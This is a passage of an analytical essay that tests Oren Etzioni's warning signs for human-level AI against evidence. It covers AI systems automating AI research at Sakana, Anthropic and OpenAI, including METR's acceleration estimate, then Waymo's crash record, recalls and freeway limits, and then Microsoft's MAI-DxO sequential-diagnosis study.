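Those early scores are badly out of date. The LessWrong user wunan pointed to an Anthropic system card (the document a developer issues with a new model) that described all of the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Models were scoring so near the top that the tests could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure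 or forecast the automation of AI research.

The benchmarks are also limited as evidence about Etzioni's sign because people do the first two steps in the table for the agent. MLE-bench gives it a goal and a scoring rule, and PaperBench gives it a finished paper to replicate. An agent with a perfect score on both would have shown that it could do only the middle steps.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to automate the whole research process. Its AI Scientist, introduced in 2024, proposed an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments, drafted a paper and reviewed the draft for about $15 a paper. People had to give it working code to start from in each research area. A second version in 2025 did not need that code. Sakana gave it the theme of a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, picked three of the papers it wrote, and submitted them with the organizers' consent.

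One of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The system had chosen to test whether an extra term in the loss function would help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. It generated arithmetic expressions as data, trained networks with and without the term, and reported that the term did not help. The system had therefore done nearly everything Etzioni mentioned in his interview, including picking a question, producing labeled data and writing a loss function. The achievement was modest, because workshops accept a larger share of papers than main conferences do, and people had set the theme and sorted through the output. Still, only five years earlier, Etzioni had said that nothing of the kind was in sight.

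### AI research at the AI companies

By 2026 agents were doing this sort of work every day at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released that September, is meant to show the public how much AI research AI performs. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. People and AI collaborate at AL3, and AI leads at AL4. At that level a person states a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and the person supervises and checks that work and makes the final decision.

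In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In February the share was under 1%, according to Lü Qian (2026) in Yicai's *Anthropic Publishes Data on the Automation of AI R&D*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. Anthropic conceded that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective, and that comparing companies would require a common method and outside checks. Some of the increase could therefore come from how staff classify their work, though probably not most of it.

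Lü also describes Anthropic's example of AI-led work, in which a data pipeline (a chain of programs that processes data automatically) fails overnight. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and asks it to solve the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes a fix and tests it. It then deals with any new problems, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

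In this case the engineer supplied the goal. People had also mostly defined success, because everyone knew what a working pipeline should produce. Claude gathered the evidence, picked a method, carried it out and made the first judgment of the result. It also chose several smaller goals when the tests revealed new problems. The engineer made the final judgment, and people had decided long before that the pipeline was worth having. Claude did not have to train a model, so this is a learning problem only in a loose sense, but the division of labor looks typical.

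A physics project divided the work in much the same way. In November 2026 Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, reported progress on defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, on a grid of separate points in space and time. Physicists had been stuck on this problem for decades. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Craig supplied a strategy and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig also judged the result, calling it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

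OpenAI makes a similar distinction about its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

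Lü reports that deciding what to do is still the weakest part of OpenAI's automated research, and that people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours. This is hard to reconcile with an intern that handles several days' work, unless "under human direction" can mean a lot of direction.

Staffing changes support this picture. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, counting only the agents that staff use interactively. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise and implementation, as one would expect if agents had taken over the middle of the process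 and left people the beginning and end.

The share of code that AI writes is a much weaker clue. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the figure as 80%, while The Decoder puts it at over 90%. More importantly, someone could make every design decision, have a model write all the code, and still be doing all the work Etzioni had in mind.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

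AI would probably not speed up research much if it only typed up what people had already worked out, so the size of the speed-up is indirect evidence of how much of the thinking AI does. Companies have mostly estimated the speed-up by asking their own staff, which is unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and poorly framed, that its questions were too coarse, and that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

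According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small group of METR researchers then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between mid-August and late October. Their combined hours came to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

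METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

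METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

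The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, used METR's figures to estimate how much AI alone had sped up progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 1.7 times the historical pace. This matches a rough calculation in which AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, making progress 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts of advanced AI much earlier as a result.

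Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected much less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying for months that their research was accelerating. He adds that anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably have missed the change, since some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released.

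Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in three stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

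Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the sense that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each:

rate of discovery = √labor × √computing power for experiments

With no extra computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally put it at about twelve.

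The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses an earlier Anthropic model, guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. Its author thought the AI Futures Project's model implied about eight times. Anthropic had estimated roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, or about forty times, but the author found that estimate hard to believe.

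Even the lower figures are some evidence about Etzioni's sign. If people still do a fraction h of their former work at the old speed, AI cannot make them more than 1/h times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran into it when human code review became the slowest part of its work. A tenfold speed-up means people do at most a tenth of their former work at the old pace, and a fivefold speed-up means at most a fifth. Either would be hard to reach if people still framed every experiment and interpreted every result unaided. But choosing research directions may never have taken a tenth of anyone's week, so people could still be making all the most important choices.

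The AI Futures Project's model provides some evidence about those choices. It typically reproduced a speed-up of 1.7 only under the assumption that by September 2026 AI already matched a median researcher in "research taste", the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. This evidence is weak because nobody measured the skill and the model had just made a large error.

Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is met when progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed a related early warning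 threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

### Whether the goal has to be the machine's own

Someone could accept all of these figures and still deny that this warning sign has appeared, because people gave the agents their goals. Etzioni's student driver decides to learn without being asked, out of what he called a "personal motivation", and in the interview he spoke of a program that would formulate "its own" problems. Kokotajlo seems to have meant something similar when he wrote that no AI had been seen "organically" identifying and framing learning problems. The requirement would fit Etzioni's view that intelligence and autonomy are separate, since a machine that learned to drive for its own reasons would be more than a better tool.

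But motivation appears only in the example. Etzioni named the sign "the automatic formulation of learning problems", and he listed the abilities of identifying, framing and shaping them. People routinely do all three for goals that someone else has set. A graduate student whose supervisor assigns the topic still formulates a learning problem when working out what to measure and where to get the data. Etzioni also told Etchemendy that machine intelligence need not work like ours, just as a Boeing 747 does not fly like a bird.

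Requiring a personal motivation would also make this a poor warning sign. If generating its own goals is enough, POET did that in 2019 and posed no threat, and a program that picked its goals at random would be even easier to write. If the requirement is for something much richer, such as a machine that decides what to learn to serve its own lasting interests, the sign might not appear until human-level AI was already here. Etzioni rejected the Turing test for that reason. Companies also have good reasons not to build such a machine, and OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. The absence of self-motivated AI is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do.

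The remaining question is whether AI can recognize a problem worth working on, regardless of who benefits from the answer, and the evidence is mixed. Agents find and solve smaller problems that nobody pointed out to them, and Sakana's system chose a research question when given only a workshop theme. But OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still make the larger choices, and no published study compares the quality of the research problems that agents and good researchers choose.

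Machines now frame and shape learning problems in use as well as in tests, at least inside the companies that build them, but they identify problems only within limits that people set. Going by the wording of Etzioni's article, this seems to meet most of the first canary's threshold, and it is certainly far more than the "last mile" he credited to machines in 2020. It is also stronger evidence than a better version of AutoML-Zero would have been, because the same general models do the work in every field and were not built specifically for this task.

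People are also setting looser limits. An agent told to make the next model better has to formulate nearly everything itself, whereas one told to reduce a particular loss has almost nothing to formulate. Similarly, when a foundation funds a laboratory to study cancer, it sets the goal, but the scientists still choose their own problems. To test whether AI has reached that point, researchers could give an agent a field and a budget, then have experts compare the problems it picked with those picked by human researchers, without knowing which were which.

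## Self-driving cars at human level

Outsiders can check Etzioni's second canary, self-driving cars, more easily than the one about learning problems. The cars drive on public roads and US law requires their operators to report crashes, while much of the evidence about learning problems comes from inside AI companies.

### What would count as human-level driving

Etzioni thought driving was far harder than anything AI had done before, because a driver must make life-or-death decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world, while dealing with other drivers and pedestrians. He also said that AI can go badly wrong in unusual situations, such as when someone crosses the street in a wheelchair. He did not explain the example, but a system's training data may include millions of walking pedestrians and very few wheelchairs, so the system may misjudge what it has detected or how fast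 it will move. A human driver would understand at once that someone is sitting in the wheelchair, even without having seen one on the road before.

He expected a longer wait than boosters like Musk did, who had said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Brooks had published dated predictions about self-driving that were also much more cautious than Musk's.

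Etzioni wanted companies to deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accident rates. But he wrote that the canary would fall "only when human-level driving is achieved", and he didn't define that. It could mean either of two things:

- **Crash rate.** The car has no more crashes per mile than people do on the same roads.
- **Range.** The car can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that an ordinary licensed driver can.

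He seems to have meant range, since he described limited cars that reduce accidents and then said that something more was necessary. But crash rates are much easier to measure, and most of the evidence is about them.

A self-driving car's operating area is the set of roads and conditions in which the company lets it drive itself. On the industry's scale, a Level 4 car does all the driving inside its operating area without human supervision, and a Level 5 car does so without being limited to such an area. A driver-out car, which Waymo calls "rider-only", has no human driver on board to take over. Most such cars still have remote assistance, so a person elsewhere can help when the software has low confidence about what to do.

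### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

To compare those miles with human driving, the company estimates how often people would have crashed on the same streets. It starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too little for a comparison. Then it gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because dense neighborhoods usually have more crashes per mile.

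The reporting rules also differ. Waymo must report even minor contact, whereas people often don't report crashes. The federal government estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would therefore understate the human rate by more than 40%.

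After these adjustments, people have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67. Over the whole distance this gives:

people: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 crashes

Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182 crashes

reduction: (1,023 − 182) / 1,023 ≈ 82%

If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the count of 182 is about 157 to 210 crashes, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. The correction for unreported crashes matters more than this random variation. Without it, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction for those is still 82%.

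The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. The table covers crashes with injuries, and its intervals come from the same calculation, which treats the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
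| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Waymo doesn't list wheelchair users separately, so the table doesn't show how well its cars handle Etzioni's example. But a 93% reduction for pedestrians would be surprising if the cars often failed to understand people crossing the street.

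Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a driverless car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from every US operator of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. This comparison would make driverless cars look too good if they caused some of the collisions in which they were hit by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

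*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's comparison, covers far fewer miles, only the first 56.7 million. It sorts crashes into eleven types and finds the largest reduction at intersections, where the newer data also show one of the largest reductions. Waymo uses the same methods for its updates and publishes the underlying counts, so others can redo the calculations.

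A study from outside the company reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, accounted for the difference in reporting rules by removing driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures. This left 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than people had in the same places. It had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Many people don't report crashes they should, so this comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

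The IIHS results vary widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a crash that people would report to the police. That seems plausible because Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, though the two studies also cover different years and kinds of crash.

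### Objections to the crash comparison

Streetsblog NYC also objects that human drivers are too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. To match Waymo's record, sober, attentive drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average. A city may well want to require better-than-average driving on its streets, but Etzioni asked only for human-level driving, and the average driver is a fair standard for that.

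Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are often empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and that this accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes hurt someone. That is a large share, but this measure concerns only how bad a crash is once it has happened. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag figures show much the same reduction as the injury figures.

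The comparison can't yet cover deaths. The US rate of fatal crashes has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, one would expect only three or four fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. Halving the risk would reduce that to about two, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so the rate on Waymo's streets may differ. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for this comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

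Waymo has two partial answers to whether its cars avoid deaths better than human drivers do. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is weaker evidence because Waymo built and ran it. The serious-injury figures make it unlikely that Waymo is worse than people at avoiding deaths, unless its rare serious crashes are unusually lethal.

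If "human-level" refers to the crash rate, Waymo's deployed cars have passed the threshold on the surface streets of several large US cities. The margin is wide enough that no single one of these objections would change that conclusion.

This verdict covers only Waymo. Operators must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company provided its driverless mileage. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In May 2026 the Miami Herald described Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as still well behind Waymo in scale. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis, and Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Researchers have compared only Waymo's safety with that of human drivers in this much detail.

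### Where the cars can drive

In September 2026, Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October, the company announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

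Waymo runs a working taxi service by ordinary standards. It was giving 500,000 rides a week by May. In California it gave 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier and its highest monthly total in the state, according to figures from the state's utilities regulator reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's service is still limited. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo responds to such doubts by saying that its cars drive millions of miles a week and meet most of the situations that people do, including pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and that its crash rate would be much higher if the cars couldn't handle them. This is a good argument, but it applies only to the places where the cars already drive.

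Many people never drive in snow, and some avoid freeways, but we still call them competent drivers. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix and has never left it could probably drive a rental car around an unfamiliar town in Vermont, though slowly. A Waymo car can't yet do the same. The cities in Waymo's crash comparison get almost no snow, so Denver's winters will be a new test.

Several of the cars' failures in 2026 happened inside their operating area, but in the kind of atypical situation that worried Etzioni. On April 20 an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, and kept going. A recall followed, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A recall of this sort normally means a software update, so the cars can stay on the road. In late May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta,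 San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. A day later it took its cars off freeways in four metropolitan areas because of trouble with construction zones, SFist (2026) reported.

Waymo issued a recall in June after its cars drove past ramp closures into construction zones, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The company began returning to freeways at the end of July. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department reported that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to pass a highway patrol car deliberately slowing traffic. It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls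 covering its robotaxis*.

Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Cars had entered closed lanes eleven times. Waymo had no final fix for this, so it was keeping its cars off freeways for now, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

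Stopped school buses are a more awkward case because they are an ordinary part of driving. New drivers learn to wait while the lights flash and the stop arm is out. Waymo cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a recall in December 2025. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was on all its cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

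Waymo reported no collisions from the closed lanes or the school buses. Eleven wrong turns into closed lanes is a small number for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, and people also drive past school buses and into roadworks. But Waymo's cars, unlike human drivers, all run much the same software, so they can repeat a mistake across the country until engineers find a fix. To respond to a police officer's raised hand, a car also has to understand what the officer wants, and Etzioni gave dealing with people as one reason driving is hard.

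### The remote helpers

Its cars can request help from a person in confusing situations. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September 2026. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or about one every 200 miles. The rate per mile had not changed since the previous quarter.

Critics ask whether a car that needs such help is driving itself. Waymo replies that its helpers supply information about the surroundings, and that an independent audit found the cars autonomous by the industry's standards. Other companies may have used remote staff differently. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, reported its driverless cars as having a remote operator. Jang points out that a remote operator might be steering the car, which would arguably make them the driver.

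Remote help affects the crash rate less than it seems to. Someone answering a question from an office is unlikely to react in time to save a cyclist who swerves into the road, so the software probably prevents most of the crashes that the cars avoid. Remote help matters more for the range of situations the cars can handle. The cars request it in the uncommon situations that Etzioni had in mind, where people still supply some of the understanding.

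If "human-level" refers to the range of conditions a car can handle, no car has reached that level, in tests or in use. IIHS says that cars able to drive without human input under all conditions "do not yet exist". This is the more likely meaning of Etzioni's sentence, so his second "canary", or warning sign, has not appeared, although it is much closer to appearing than it was in 2020.

### Driving without general intelligence

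Kokotajlo thought the other three canaries would mean human-level AI was close, but he did not comment on driving in *Response to Oren Etzioni*. He may have had nothing to add, though driving does seem different from the other three.

The reason to think that driving needs general intelligence is that engineers can't list in advance all the strange things that turn up on roads. A car that braked for everything unfamiliar would be slow, maddening and sometimes dangerous, so a self-driving car has to work out what an unfamiliar object is likely to do. It also has to work out what people are likely to do, which depends on what they want.

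Driving is also unusually easy to work on as an engineering problem. The car only has to reach its destination, obey the law and avoid hitting anything. Every mile produces data, and companies can replay difficult moments in simulation as often as they like. The car has to predict where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, but it rarely has to work out why they are crossing. When its predictions are uncertain, it can usually slow down or stop, and it can request help. With enough money and time, a company can work through the common cases and then the less common ones until few are left.

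Waymo's record largely supports the second view. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco traffic, but their software can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. Waymo took eleven years to get from its first project to a public driverless service, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in a few months because they already know what children, dogs and police officers are like. If we apply the reasoning Etzioni used to dismiss AlphaGo, Waymo's engineers deserve most of the credit for a low crash rate inside a mapped area.

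A low crash rate is weak evidence that human-level AI is near, because a well-funded company could probably have achieved it either way, so Etzioni was right not to count limited self-driving cars. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a low crash rate by 2026 was 70% likely if human-level AI was near and 50% likely if it was far off. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so seeing a low crash rate raises a 10% estimate that human-level AI is near to only about 13%.

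A car that could drive in all the places and conditions a person can would be much stronger evidence of human-level AI, particularly if it had learned to drive from general knowledge and a few lessons. The distinction between specialized driving systems and general AI models is already less sharp than it was. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini. If cars came to depend on general models like Gemini, their progress would be better evidence of progress in AI as a whole.

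But the absence of such a car is weak evidence that human-level AI is far off. General-purpose models learned to prove theorems and run experiments while the best driverless cars still had trouble with traffic cones, and the companies building those models didn't need to solve driving first. Even if AI matched people at every kind of office work, someone would still have to make it react fast enough on a computer that fits in a car, test it in the snow, and get approval from the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

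## AI doctors

Etzioni's third canary is an AI that could do a doctor's job, whether or not any government would license it. He conceded in 2020 that AI could already analyze medical images with superhuman accuracy, but he didn't count this because it was "only a narrow slice" of the job. In the article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints, he wrote that an AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. It would have to approximate human doctors "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances", though it wouldn't have to pass for human.

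An AI system that can diagnose only one disease does not meet this threshold, even if it works without supervision. In 2018, two years before Etzioni's list, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, whose only function is to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It gives a result without a doctor looking at the photographs. In its main trial, it caught 87% of the people who had this damage and correctly cleared about 91% of those who didn't.

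A doctor can do everything Etzioni named by talking. He didn't mention surgery or physical examination, and it seems fair to let an AI doctor rely on a nurse to press on the abdomen and draw blood, as a doctor on a video call does. The sign is demanding because it is broad. As Kokotajlo pointed out, a doctor has to be good at many different things at once and also at combining them.

### Working out what is wrong

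The largest recent test of AI diagnosis is Microsoft's study of the MAI-DxO system, which appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Most earlier tests gave the AI a neat case summary and asked for the diagnosis, often as a multiple-choice question. Dominic King, who leads the health team at Microsoft AI, said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that no patient had ever come to him with a nice summary.

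Microsoft therefore made its test-takers ask for the facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. The AI or human doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and that antibiotics haven't helped. They can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

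A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it specifically. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. The researchers first tried replying "Not Available", but this revealed which lines of inquiry departed from the real case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly improper and judged that none leaked the diagnosis. Another model then graded the final answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that any error would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

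MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks tests that would tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check for mistakes. The Chinese news report *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a case in which this helped. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. Without the panel, OpenAI's GPT-5 ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an old gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

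The study used 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors' scores on the journal cases understate their ability. In the 2025 version, 21 American and British generalists with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%. They could not use search engines, because the original cases are online. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and did about 36 cases apiece. A family doctor would normally refer a patient this puzzling to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the whole range of cases. The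 newer study let some physicians look things up, which raised their score by 14 points, but it still compared MAI-DxO only with individual physicians.

The emergency cases are a fairer test for generalists, and on them the gap shrinks from 47 points to 33, which is still very large. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes these cases as coming from de-identified hospital records, in a form close to discharge summaries, so the patients had been ill enough to have hospital records.

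None of the journal cases involved a healthy person, so they can't show how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that isn't there, which matters a great deal in an ordinary clinic. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a serious illness, and a system catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm for 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 sick people and 495 well ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false, and many of the well patients would have scans and biopsies they didn't need.

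The most important result for Etzioni's purposes may be that little of the skill comes from Microsoft's panel. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, got 78.6% of the journal cases right on its own and 81.9% with the panel (MAI-DxO). The panel mostly saved money, cutting the average bill for tests from $7,850 to $4,735, though it helped weaker models more. Memorized cases don't seem to explain the scores, because the systems did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended. OpenAI didn't build o3 to be a doctor, so its diagnoses are stronger evidence of general progress than Waymo's driving is.

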